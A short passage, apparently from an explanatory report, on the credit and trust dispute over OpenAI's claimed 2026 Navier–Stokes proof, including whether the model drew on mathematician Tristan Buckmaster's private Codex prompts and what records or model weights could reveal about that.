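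The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof in September was harder to resolve because it concerned what had gone into the search. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge had worked privately on related problems for about a year, building on research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They used several AI models, including OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI says its agents started work on 1 September, after it heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and had the result by 5 September.

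Buckmaster asked OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck whether the company's model had had access to his private Codex prompts. According to Buckmaster's account in Scientific American, Bubeck said no, but would not say whether the model's training had involved user data, which might have included those prompts. Lean's acceptance of the proof doesn't show whether the model drew on them. OpenAI's records could show what instructions the agents received and which texts the model trained on. But even with those records, nobody could tell from the network's weights whether a particular text had led it to a particular step.
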